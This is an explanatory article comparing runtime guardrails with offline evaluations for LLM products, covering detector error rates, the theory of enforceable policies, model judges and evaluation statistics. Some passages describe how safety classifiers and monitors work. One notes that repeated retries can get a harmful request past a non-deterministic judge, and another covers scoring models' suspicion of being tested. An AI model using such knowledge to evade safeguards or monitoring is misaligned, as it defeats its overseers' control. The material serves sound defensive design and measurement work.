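# Guardrails and offline evaluations: enforcing model behaviour on live traffic and measuring it beforehand

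## What an evaluation does and what a guardrail does

Companies that build products on large language models have two main ways of checking that a product keeps to its rules. An evaluation runs the model, or the whole system around it, on cases chosen in advance and measures how it behaves, without affecting live users. A guardrail sits between the running system and its users or tools, checks each live request, reply or action, and can block, change or redirect it before it takes effect. Both need a detector, the part that does the judging, which can be a fixed rule, a small trained classifier, or a second language model that checks the text against written criteria.

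The vocabulary is less settled than those definitions suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts worked on, defines evaluations as systematic assessments "before or after deployment", which is broad enough to include scoring live traffic. Its glossary uses "safeguard" for any protective measure and has no entry for "guardrail". Security researchers use "guardrail" more narrowly. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), describes a guardrail as a function with two possible outputs, allow and block. If the output is "block", a stock safe reply replaces the model's own.

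### A support assistant, checked twice

For example, a shop might have an assistant that answers customers in a chat window. It can look up accounts and orders, but it must never tell one customer anything about another.

To evaluate it, the team sets up a copy of the system, fills the database with invented customers and writes 500 conversations. In 300 of them, the customer asks about something ordinary, such as a late parcel, a refund or which email address is on the account. In the other 200, the customer tries to get someone else's data, for example by claiming to be the account holder's husband or quoting a neighbour's order number. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, includes a harder case of this kind, in which the agent receives a request, disguised as a regulator's, for the "full package" of a case file and has to filter out the protected fields.

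Overnight, a script plays all 500 conversations to the assistant and saves the transcripts. A grader then searches each transcript for data that belongs to anyone but the customer in the chat. The grader has a complete list of who owns which phone number because the team invented the customers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes an evaluation as these same two parts, an input to the AI system and grading logic applied to the output. The report shows leaks in 40 conversations, all among the 200 attempts. The leak rate is 8% of conversations or 20% of attempts, so a reader who sees only one of those figures needs to ask which it is.

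The guardrail runs during the day, on real customers' chats. Each time the assistant looks something up and drafts a reply, the guardrail checks the draft before the chat window shows it. It finds every email address, phone number and order number in the draft and compares them with the logged-in account. If they all match, the reply goes out. If one belongs to someone else, the guardrail either blanks it or replaces the whole draft with a stock sentence. Ready-made components can do some of this. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls on agents, lists Presidio as a component that detects and redacts sensitive content in the data passing to and from an agent's tools. A detector that only recognises personal data would not be enough for the shop, though, because it would also blank the customer's own address.

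*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) describes a real evaluation similar to the invented one. It tested nine models as agents on a business database of synthetic records, asking them for three kinds of information they should not disclose: other customers' personal data, internal metrics, and confidential company knowledge. Each simulated company got 80 queries of each kind, 240 in all, and a language model graded whether the agent had refused. On single questions to the business-to-business company, no model refused more than 2.1% of the time, and several refused only 0.4% of the time, or once in 240 queries. The models date from early 2025, so these figures are out of date. A failure to refuse was also not always a leak. The grader looked for a refusal or some sign that the agent knew the information was confidential, so an agent that searched badly and found nothing useful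 also counted as a failure.

### What follows from sitting in the request path

The shop's evaluation can crash without any customer noticing, but it also can't stop anything. The guardrail can stop only what passes through the point where it runs, which in the shop is the assistant's replies. If the assistant has an email tool and sends the wrong invoice to the wrong person, a check on the reply comes too late. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework for agents, tests guardrails just before the final reply, so it restricts its main test to cases where the reply itself does the harm. *DUMA-Bench* includes a case that a check on replies would miss, in which an agent writes resolution notes on a support ticket and must keep personal data out of those as well.

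Because a guardrail sits in the path of live traffic, the customer also has to wait while it runs. An evaluation can run overnight, so it can use a slow, expensive grader. According to the AI Evals FAQ's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, a page of advice for practitioners, guardrails typically have a few milliseconds and therefore tend to be simple, using pattern matching, word lists, format checks or light classifiers. These traits are common but don't define a guardrail, which is any check placed where it can act before the reply goes out. Defences that consult a whole language model can therefore qualify, and Wang and colleagues count them as guardrails.

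Evaluations and guardrails also work from different information. The evaluation's grader has the answer key and the finished transcript. Suppose a customer extracts a first name in one reply, a street in the next and a house number four turns later. The full transcript shows an address leak, but a guardrail checking the first reply has only a first name to go on. Some guardrails also use earlier turns, but the later ones haven't happened yet. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give in industrial settings, goes beyond the transcript and bases its verdict partly on simulated consequences. It describes itself as an offline evaluation framework rather than a general online guardrail. The guardrail's one advantage in information is that it checks the real request, which may include a trick that nobody on the team thought of when they wrote the 500 conversations.

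Their outputs also differ. The evaluation produces a number about a population of cases, subject to sampling error. If 500 conversations contain 40 leaks, the leak rate is 8% and the 95% margin is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so another 500 conversations of the same kind could easily have given 6% or 10%. That may be precise enough to decide whether version B of the assistant leaks less than version A. The guardrail produces an action on one reply to one person, with no other cases to average over.

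This changes who is affected by a mistake. When an evaluation's grader is wrong, the reader of the report gets a bad number. Anthropic describes a case in which its model Opus 4.5 scored 42% on a research benchmark until someone found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, the score was 95%. A team that finds such faults can fix the test and run it again, though a score that is too high can still hurt users if the team releases the assistant because of it. When a guardrail raises a false alarm, a customer who asked for their own order number doesn't get it. When it misses, a stranger gets someone's phone number, and the team can't undo that by running the guardrail again. The AI Evals FAQ says that teams treat a guardrail's false positives as production bugs. Which kind of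 error is worse depends on the product. The FAQ's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* gives the examples of medical advice, where a miss may do more harm, and creative writing, where blocking legitimate work may be worse than an occasional poor output.

### One detector, three arrangements

The same detector can serve as both an evaluation and a guardrail. The code that compares phone numbers with the account could grade the overnight transcripts and guard the live replies. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses a single prompted model for both. The model receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the agent's proposed action, and answers "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". On prepared test items, the answer is scored. During a live task, an answer of "unsafe" blocks the action, and the agent gets a short explanation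 and proposes another action from the same state.

That last step affects how a guardrail can be tested. *SafeMCP* (2026), a paper on defending agents that use tools, first ran an agent through 144 test cases with no guardrail and had a language model sort the recorded runs into safe and unsafe. It then tested most of the guardrails in its comparison on those recordings. It argues that recordings are enough for a guardrail that can only stop an action, because the guardrail would have stopped a live run at the same point. A guardrail that sends the agent back to try something else leads to steps that aren't in the recording, so the paper tested its own guardrail and one other while the agent was running.

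A detector can also run on real traffic without blocking any replies. This live measurement falls between an evaluation and a guardrail. Vendors often call it online evaluation, but their terminology varies. Comet's *Guardrails overview* distinguishes guardrails from online evaluation by whether the check blocks, with online evaluation scoring a sample of traffic after the system has logged it. Arthur's *Guardrails, Evals, and Policies* calls the same check a guardrail when it runs in the request path and an "eval" when it runs over yesterday's traffic.

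Measuring live traffic is useful because prepared conversations are based on a guess about what customers will do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, points out that testing before release mostly happens in controlled environments that cannot account for real-world dynamics, and that a model may answer the same input differently each time. The report defines monitoring as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. For the shop, that could mean scoring a tenth of the previous day's replies every night. This would show leaks that the 500 conversations never provoked, but Anthropic names two drawbacks. Problems reach users before the team hears of them, and live traffic has no correct answers to score against.

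### Refusals, instructions and guardrail metrics

Much of what people loosely call a guardrail is part of the model. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a well-trained assistant will often refuse on its own to give out a neighbour's address, but the same model could also leak it. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a checker for agents' tool calls, distinguishes safety trained into the agent from an external verifier, which needs no retraining and catches mistakes that the trained model still makes. In Wang and colleagues' formal version of this distinction, a jailbreak succeeds only if the model produces the harmful content and the guardrail lets it pass.

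A line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, is not a guardrail either. "Never reveal other customers' data" is input that the model may or may not follow. When Huang and colleagues added explicit instructions to decline sensitive requests, refusal rates on single questions rose from near zero to between 1.7% and 62.9%, depending on the model. The rate for the best model, GPT-4o mini, fell to 47.9% in conversations of several turns. The instructions also made some models worse at their ordinary work, though a few were unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on a set of customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. Newer models may well follow such instructions better, and the shop could find out by running an evaluation. A guardrail would still be separate, because it acts on the draft whether or not the model followed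 its instructions.

The term "guardrail metric" comes from A/B testing, in which a company gives two versions of a product to two groups of real users and compares the results. A guardrail metric is a figure that must not get worse while the team tries to improve another one. The shop might test whether a chattier assistant resolves more tickets, with complaints as the guardrail metric, and abandon the change if complaints go up. Such a test can take days or weeks, and the team uses it to decide whether to adopt a version of the product. It doesn't block individual replies, so in the terms above it is a form of live measurement.

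### Counting a detector's errors

The detector can make two kinds of error in either job, and a table with four cells is enough to describe both. Suppose the shop takes one reply from each of the 500 test conversations, choosing the leaking reply where there was a leak, and runs the guardrail's detector on these replies.

| | Reply leaks another customer's data | Reply is harmless |
|---|---|---|
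| Detector flags it | 36 | 23 |
| Detector lets it through | 4 | 437 |

The four misses might be phone numbers that the assistant spelled out in words. Some of the 23 false alarms might be replies to customers who asked where their gift was going, which included the recipient's address that the customer had typed in.

The detector caught 36 of the 40 real leaks, so its recall is 36/40, or 90%, and its miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is 10%. It flagged 23 of the 460 harmless replies, so its false positive rate is 23/460, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that were real leaks, here 36/59, or 61%. Prevalence is the share of all replies that leak, here 40/500, or 8%. It describes the traffic and doesn't depend on the detector.

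The most common mistake is to confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the first is 5% and the second is 39%, from the same 23 replies. The names of these measures also vary. Wang and colleagues use "false positive rate" as above, but their "pass guardrail rate", the share of attacks that the guardrail classifies as safe, corresponds to the miss rate measured on attacks.

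If the detector screened the same 500 replies live, four leaks would reach customers and 23 people would lose an answer they were entitled to. An evaluation that used this detector as its grader could still recover the true leak rate, p. The detector flags 90% of the leaks and 5% of the other replies, so the share of replies it flags is 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p). It flagged 59 of 500, or 11.8%, and solving for p gives (0.118 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.08, the correct 8%. This correction requires knowing the error rates and having reason to think they hold for the cases at hand. It fixes the average without identifying which flags were wrong, so it wouldn't help the 23 people who lost their answers.

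Apart from simple rules, most detectors return a score, say from 0 to 1, and the threshold is the score above which the guardrail acts. Lowering it catches more leaks but raises more false alarms. In the shop example, a lower threshold might catch 39 of the 40 leaks and flag 60 harmless replies, for a recall of 97.5% and a false positive rate of 13%. An evaluation can store the scores and report the errors at every threshold, but a guardrail has to run at one. Leaks are also probably much rarer in live traffic than the 8% in the test, which lowers the guardrail's precision even if the detector works as well as it did there.

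## Choosing what to block and what only to measure

The shop's guardrail enforces one rule, but a real team has dozens. The team's assistant should never send out a card number, should give correct answers, should be polite, and should treat Spanish-speaking and English-speaking customers equally well. A guardrail that judges one conversation at a time can't enforce the rule about equal treatment, however accurate its detector is, because no single conversation breaks that rule. Computer-security researchers worked out the limits of this kind of enforcement well before companies began to deploy language models.

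### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it if the next step would break a security policy. Firewalls work this way, and so does a guardrail that either lets a reply through or stops it. A run, or execution, is the whole sequence of steps that the program takes. For the shop's assistant, that is one conversation with all its lookups and replies. A policy is any condition on the set of runs that a system can produce. Schneider kept this definition broad on purpose and then worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce:

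1. The monitor has only the current run to go on, so it has to decide by a test on single runs. The policy must therefore amount to "every run passes the test".
2. The monitor can't know how the run will continue, and the program might end at any moment. If the run so far fails the test, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have put things right. The policy must therefore be one that no later step can repair.
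3. The monitor has to act at some definite point, so every run that breaks the policy must do so within a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, a technical term for rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". In symbols, if T is the test and a run r fails it, there is some step i such that every run beginning with the first i steps of r also fails T. Schneider concludes that a monitor that can only stop a run cannot enforce any policy outside this class. Such a monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as those whose test it cannot compute.

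"Never send a card number" is a safety property. The violation is there in the draft, and nothing the assistant writes afterwards undoes it.

A monitor can also keep track of earlier steps. Schneider's example is a policy against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in the "no file read" state and allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the "file read" state, which has no rule permitting a send, so the next attempt to send ends the run. The shop could use the same two states to stop its assistant from emailing anyone outside the company once it has opened a staff-only file. The card-number rule also has to keep track of earlier steps, in case the assistant gives out the number four digits at a time. Twelve digits would already have gone out before the monitor could block the fourth group, so the team would do better to forbid any digits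 other than the last four.

Adding a deadline can turn an unenforceable requirement into a safety property. "Every customer who asks for a human eventually gets one" is unenforceable because a human might still join later, so a monitor can never detect a violation. Schneider discusses the same problem with access to a shared resource and notes that a maximum waiting time solves it. If the requirement is "A human joins within ten minutes", the monitor can detect a violation once ten minutes have passed. Ending the chat then wouldn't help the customer, so the monitor would have to call somebody instead.

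### Monitors that can change a run

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), asked what else a monitor can enforce if it can do more than stop the program. Their model, the edit automaton, can suppress steps the program attempts and insert steps on the program's behalf. They judge a monitor by its soundness (its output always obeys the policy) and its transparency (it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy).

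A monitor that can only stop a run can't meet both standards if a run may break the rule for a while and then comply. Suppose every refund needs a matching entry in the shop's ledger, and the assistant pays first and writes the entry afterwards, so the run breaks the rule between the two steps. If the monitor stops the run at the payment, it ruins a run that was about to comply. If it lets the payment through, the assistant may crash before writing the entry. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the entry arrives and then release both, provided that the assistant can carry on without confirmation of the payment. Ligatti and colleagues prove that such monitors can enforce strictly more than the safety properties. The gain in the refund example comes from postponing the decision. Merely replacing a bad step with a harmless one adds little, and Schneider had already treated it as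 much the same as stopping.

The same problem comes up when a chat window shows a reply word by word. Suppose any reply that quotes a refund amount must also give the deadline for claiming it. A reply that quotes the amount first breaks this rule until it gives the deadline. A guardrail that can only cut off the stream would stop good replies before they gave the deadline. Holding the reply until it is complete lets the guardrail enforce the rule, but the customer waits longer for the first word.

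### Requirements about many runs

Some requirements apply to many runs at once, and editing a single run doesn't help meet them. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave these requirements their name. An ordinary property is the set of runs that pass a test. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, where each inner set contains all the runs one system can produce, so it specifies which whole systems are acceptable.

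One of their examples is response time. A monitor can check whether the mean response time in each run is under one second by looking at one run at a time, but it can't check the mean over all runs that way. If 99 chats average 0.5 seconds and one averages 3 seconds, with the same number of replies in each, the overall mean is 0.525 seconds. The slow chat breaks the per-run rule, but the system still satisfies the overall rule, which a monitor with access only to that chat couldn't determine. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, adds robustness and information flow to the requirements that need a comparison of several runs. His overview also covers algorithms for monitoring such requirements, known as hyperproperties, so the limit applies only to monitors with access to one run.

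Some requirements apply to overall rates rather than to single responses, such as "refuse no more often in Spanish than in English". Suppose the team sends the assistant 1,000 comparable, harmless requests in each language, and it refuses 60 in Spanish and 40 in English. The violation is the gap of 2 percentage points, which has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points either way, so even 2,000 requests are only just enough to show that a gap exists. A guardrail that counted refusals across all chats could detect the gap, but it would have no sensible way to correct it. It could overturn the next Spanish refusal, whether or not that refusal was right, or refuse an English-speaking customer's request to make the rates more equal.

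The requirement "be right 95% of the time" also applies to many replies taken together, so one wrong answer doesn't break it, and neither do 25 in 500. The team could try to enforce the stricter rule that every answer must be right, but they would need a detector that can recognise a wrong answer without an answer key.

Blocking more runs can never break a safety property, as Schneider points out, since an assistant that sends nothing can't leak anything, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If blocking removes runs until the system always outputs the secret bit, the system leaks it every time, even though each remaining run was acceptable before. Similarly, a guardrail that raises more false alarms in Spanish than in English can create unequal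 treatment in an assistant that had none.

### Four practical tests

A guardrail may be a poor choice even for a requirement it can enforce in principle. Schneider's monitor applies its test without error, but real detectors make mistakes, and these add up across guardrails. If five guardrails each independently block 1% of harmless replies, together they block 4.9%. Before adding a guardrail, a team should ask whether it can detect the violation by the time it has to act, whether the harm is severe or irreversible, whether reviewers agree on what counts as a violation, and whether there is an acceptable action to take.

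Recognition often fails because the deciding fact isn't in the text. The shop's assistant can't tell from a message whether the writer is the account holder's husband. Teams then check a proxy instead. This is legitimate in Schneider's terms, because enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the one the team wants, but the stricter policy also stops some acceptable runs.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often guards block harmless writes by agents that change records in a database. After an agent reads a record and plans a change, somebody else may alter the record before the agent writes. A version guard blocks the write if the record's version number has changed. A predicate guard checks the facts that make the write safe, for instance that a data snapshot still counts as validated. In scripted trials on a PostgreSQL database, neither guard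 let through an unsafe write under the conditions that the researchers had declared, while writing with no guard was unsafe in 45.5% of trials. In the 1,600 trials per guard where the intervening change was harmless, the version guard blocked 80% of writes and the predicate guard blocked none. The 80% reflects the mix of cases in the test, so it doesn't predict the rate on live traffic. The predicate guard let through all five extra hazards that its written conditions didn't cover.

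Severity matters because blocking stops acceptable responses and actions whenever the detector flags them by mistake. Nobody can take back an address once a stranger has read it, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't restore it. The shop can correct a wrong delivery date with a second message if someone notices the mistake, so it may be enough to measure the error rate and fix the cause.

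To test agreement, two reviewers can label the same replies separately. Suppose each reads 200 replies and marks 10 as rude, but only 4 of those are the same replies. They agree on 188 of the 200 replies, or 94%, but on only 4 of the 16 that at least one of them marked as rude. Whether a guardrail blocked or allowed each of the other 12, one of the reviewers would call it a mistake. Reviewers looking for card numbers would probably mark nearly the same replies, and any disagreement would be an oversight they could settle by looking again.

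The last test is whether the team has a suitable response when the detector flags something. A guardrail can blank part of a reply, refuse, or ask the model for another draft, but for some failures none of these is good enough. If a customer writes that they intend to harm themselves and the assistant's draft is clumsy, a stock refusal may do more harm than the draft, so the team needs a better action, such as bringing in a trained person, before it switches the guardrail on. A fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model, can make blocking more tolerable because a false alarm then leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Anthropic uses one for Claude Fable 5, where an Opus model can answer most requests that the classifiers block.

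### Model judges in the request path

Practitioners disagree about whether a language model should judge outputs while the user waits. The AI Evals FAQ, which the machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain publishes, recommends using fast, simple guardrails only for clear-cut, high-impact failures, such as leaked personal data or invalid code, and leaving subjective or nuanced criteria to evaluators that run afterwards. Its page on correcting outputs in production advises teams to "almost never" use a slow or non-deterministic model judge as a guardrail, though the FAQ allows for exceptions.

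Non-determinism is a particular problem when users can retry a request. If a judge catches a given harmful request 90% of the time and its misses are independent, a user who sends the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A fixed rule that blocks the request once will block it every time, so the user has to reword it.

Anthropic nevertheless puts model judges in the request path. It describes a two-stage check for cyber misuse of Fable 5. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also has an "auto mode" in which a model judges actions before they run.

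*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on the same family of defences, replaced separate classifiers for requests and replies with a single one that judges each reply together with the request that led to it. Human testers then found 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, which is evidence for using the combined classifier. It needed more computing power, so the researchers put a lightweight classifier in front of it to screen every exchange.

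The FAQ allows a similar setup, in which a slow judge handles only the minority of cases that are borderline. Its general advice still holds for most product teams. The shop can compare phone numbers with an account in a few milliseconds, and a model judge would add delay and new errors to a check that already works. A model judge makes sense when no simple rule can recognise the violation, the harm is severe, and the developer has the data to train a dedicated classifier and measure its errors. Requests for help with ransomware meet the first two conditions, since they can come in any wording, and Anthropic meets the third. Anthropic also accepts more false alarms on Fable 5 in return for catching more misuse. A team that rents its model from another company usually can't read the activations. It might buy a ready-made judge instead, but the FAQ warns against using one without reading its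 prompt.

### Allow, monitor or block

With live measurement, a team can let a request through and follow up on the detector's verdict later, which is a middle option between blocking the request and ignoring it. In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's classifiers use for cybersecurity. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, writes that their purpose is to decide whether the model should allow, monitor or block a request.

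Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It intends to block all prohibited use, such as building ransomware, because it helps attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits or penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences), although security professionals do this work every day. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who is asking and with whose permission, which the wording of a request can't establish. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction, as a safety margin against riskier ones that look similar. It doesn't intend to block benign work such as debugging or installing patches. Offline monitoring supplements the classifiers.

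Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier release, was available only to vetted security partners. For that reason, probes monitored three similar categories but blocked nothing, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the model's system card. Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk requests in later general releases. The decision to block therefore depended on who had access to the model as well as on the content of the request.

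Anthropic now applies the same reasoning to individual customers. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a system in which verified defenders could apply to have the blocks on high-risk dual use adjusted, but not the blocks on prohibited use. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced that single level of access with three. Defense Access is for work such as malware analysis, Red Team Access is for authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access is for authorised testing of critical infrastructure. In exchange for less blocking, members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, with some exemptions.

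Monitoring can still lead to action, but the action comes later and usually affects an account rather than a reply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists warnings, throttling, suspension and termination. These suit misuse that takes many requests, where stopping the later ones still prevents some of the harm, but not a leak that is complete in one reply.

Like an evaluation, monitoring can use slower and more careful judges. Anthropic describes using real-time classifiers to block and "more powerful offline classifiers" to look for jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review of traffic that had passed without a blocking filter. Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the unfiltered period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them, and all but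 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Ten requirements, sorted

The table applies these tests to requirements for the shop's assistant and for a general-purpose one. "Hold" means the guardrail delays a step until a condition is true.

| Requirement | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
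| Never send a full card number | Block | The draft shows the violation, reviewers agree on it, and the guardrail can blank the digits |
| Never show one customer another's data | Block | The guardrail can compare the draft with the account, and nobody can undo a leak |
| Send no outside email after opening a staff-only file | Block the tool call | One run shows the violation, if the guardrail remembers the file access |
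| Match every refund with a ledger entry | Hold the payment | The run breaks the rule briefly before it complies, so stopping it would ruin good runs |
| Bring in a human within ten minutes of a request | Call someone before the limit | The time limit makes failure visible, but ending the chat wouldn't help the customer |
| Give no help with ransomware | Block, with a trained model judge | The harm is severe and no simple rule covers every wording |
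| Help with penetration testing only if the user has permission | Block by default; allow and monitor verified users | The request doesn't show whether the user has permission |
| Be polite | Measure | Reviewers disagree about individual replies, and the harm is usually small |
| Be right 95% of the time | Measure | One wrong answer doesn't break the rule, and live traffic has no answer key |
| Refuse no more often in Spanish than in English | Measure | The violation is a gap between two groups, and blocking replies could widen it |

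## Building an evaluation: test cases, graders and safe test conditions

The shop can't enforce "be right 95% of the time" one reply at a time, so it has to measure how often its assistant is right. The team states what it wants to know, collects cases, writes a grading rule, checks the grader's results against human judgments, runs the cases (several times if the answers vary) and reports the result with a margin of error. At every step, the team can do things that a live check can't, mainly because no customer is waiting.

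### The question and the cases

A usable evaluation question specifies a behaviour, a population and the figure needed to answer it. For example, "Is the assistant reliable?" could become "Does the assistant correctly answer at least 95% of customers' questions about refunds and deliveries?" Some questions are harder to test because nobody can stage the real event. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, describes how developers first work out how a system could cause harm and then design proxy tasks to estimate whether it can. Adding more test cases won't reveal that a proxy task is a poor one.

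The shop can take test cases from its logs, its staff or a language model. Logs have customers' actual wording, including typos, but they only cover what people asked in the past, and the team has to remove personal data first. Staff know the awkward cases, such as a gift bought with two vouchers and returned after a price cut. A language model can write a thousand variants in an hour, though many will be similar. The team can include as many rare cases as it likes, whereas a live check covers them only when they occur.

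Suppose the team collects 400 questions this way and holds out another 200 that the people tuning the assistant never see. If the score on the 400 keeps rising while the score on the 200 stays flat, the tuning is improving the assistant's answers to those 400 questions but not to customers' questions in general.

### The grading rule and the grader

The grader can use the finished transcript, an answer key giving the correct refund for each case, and the test database, which shows whether the assistant recorded the refund. It can take several minutes over each case.

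The rule still has to settle borderline cases. A model might give the right amount but the wrong deadline, or correct a mistake two turns later. *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how a model's own values shape its answers, gives a model judge a detailed rule for scoring signs that another model suspects a test. The scale separates hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" from confident ones, and the rule lists kinds of remark that count only if the model making them connects them with being tested.

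Next, people label a sample of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the team compares the two. This comparison gives the grader's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged (one minus the false positive rate). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 96.8%). The researchers then used both figures to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, which assumes that its error rates were the same across all of them.

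### How many cases are enough

The 400 questions are a sample of all the questions that customers might ask, so the score is an estimate. Miller (2024) sets out the statistics in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For pass/fail results, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of independent cases. If the assistant passes 90% of 400 cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 points either way, from 87% to 93%. The assistant's 95% target is above this interval, which is enough to conclude that the assistant misses it.

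It takes far more cases to tell whether a new version is slightly better. Suppose the team wants to detect a change of 2 points. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, which corresponds to the 1.96, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one, which adds 0.84. If each version gets its own independent cases, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 3,500.

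With only 400 cases per version, the smallest change that the team could detect this reliably is about 6 points.

Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed to detect a difference between them, because some cases are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out when the scores are subtracted. Miller's formula for this design uses the variance of the case-by-case differences.

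Suppose that, out of every 100 cases, version B succeeds on 4 where version A fails and fails on 2 where A succeeds. The variance is then 0.06 − 0.02², or 0.0596, and the team needs about 1,170 cases, a third as many. A live check can't make this comparison because each customer gets an answer from only one version.

On the shop's 400 cases, the same pattern would give 16 fixes and 8 breakages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test for paired pass/fail results. The test uses only the 24 cases where the versions disagree and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Since 24 coin tosses would split 16 to 8 or more unevenly about 15% of the time, the team can't yet conclude that B is better. It can run more cases before deciding.

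All of this arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent. If the 400 cases were really 40 situations in ten wordings each, and the assistant always passed or failed all ten together, the team would have only 40 independent results and a margin of 9 points instead of 3. Miller found a similar effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he ignored the grouping and 1.34 when he accounted for it.

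A model may answer the same question differently each time, which is another source of noise that repeated runs can reduce. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions, and having them answer each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The gain is limited because more answers to one question give no information about other questions. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour the team set out to measure.

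Many published comparisons skip these calculations. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for them, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If the shop's standard error were too small by that much, its 3-point margin should be between 5 and 7.5 points.

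### Correcting for a fallible judge

Suppose staff graded version A by hand and found 10% of its answers wrong. To save time, the team grades version B with a model judge, which flags 12% as wrong. The judge makes mistakes, so B may not be worse than A. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, the same as the shop's leak detector, so the team can correct the 12% in the same way.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

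true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For version B, that is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.85, or about 8.2%. On this estimate, B makes fewer mistakes than A.

The raw figure was too high because most answers are correct, so the judge has many more chances to mark a correct answer wrong than to miss an error. With these error rates, the judge overstates the share of wrong answers when the true share is below a third and understates it when the true share is above that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that every imperfect judge has such a crossover point, so an apparent improvement between two models can come from the judge alone.

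The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because the team only has estimates of the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the combined uncertainty. If the judge graded 400 answers, and the team measured its error rates on 100 wrong and 100 correct answers that people had labelled, the margin around 8.2% is about 6 points either way. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the margin would only narrow to 4.6 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the specificity. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample and then using the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. Here, labelling 180 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, instead of 100 of each, would narrow the margin to about 5 points.

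For a single measurement, the shop would do better without the judge. If staff graded 200 randomly chosen answers themselves and found 8.2% wrong, the margin of error would be 3.8 points. The judge becomes worthwhile when the team can use the same labels to correct its verdicts on many versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this assumes the judge's error rates are the same for every model. If version C writes longer answers and the judge passes too many long answers, the old correction will be wrong. The paper also warns that the correction is unstable for weak judges. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the correction divides by 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the result.

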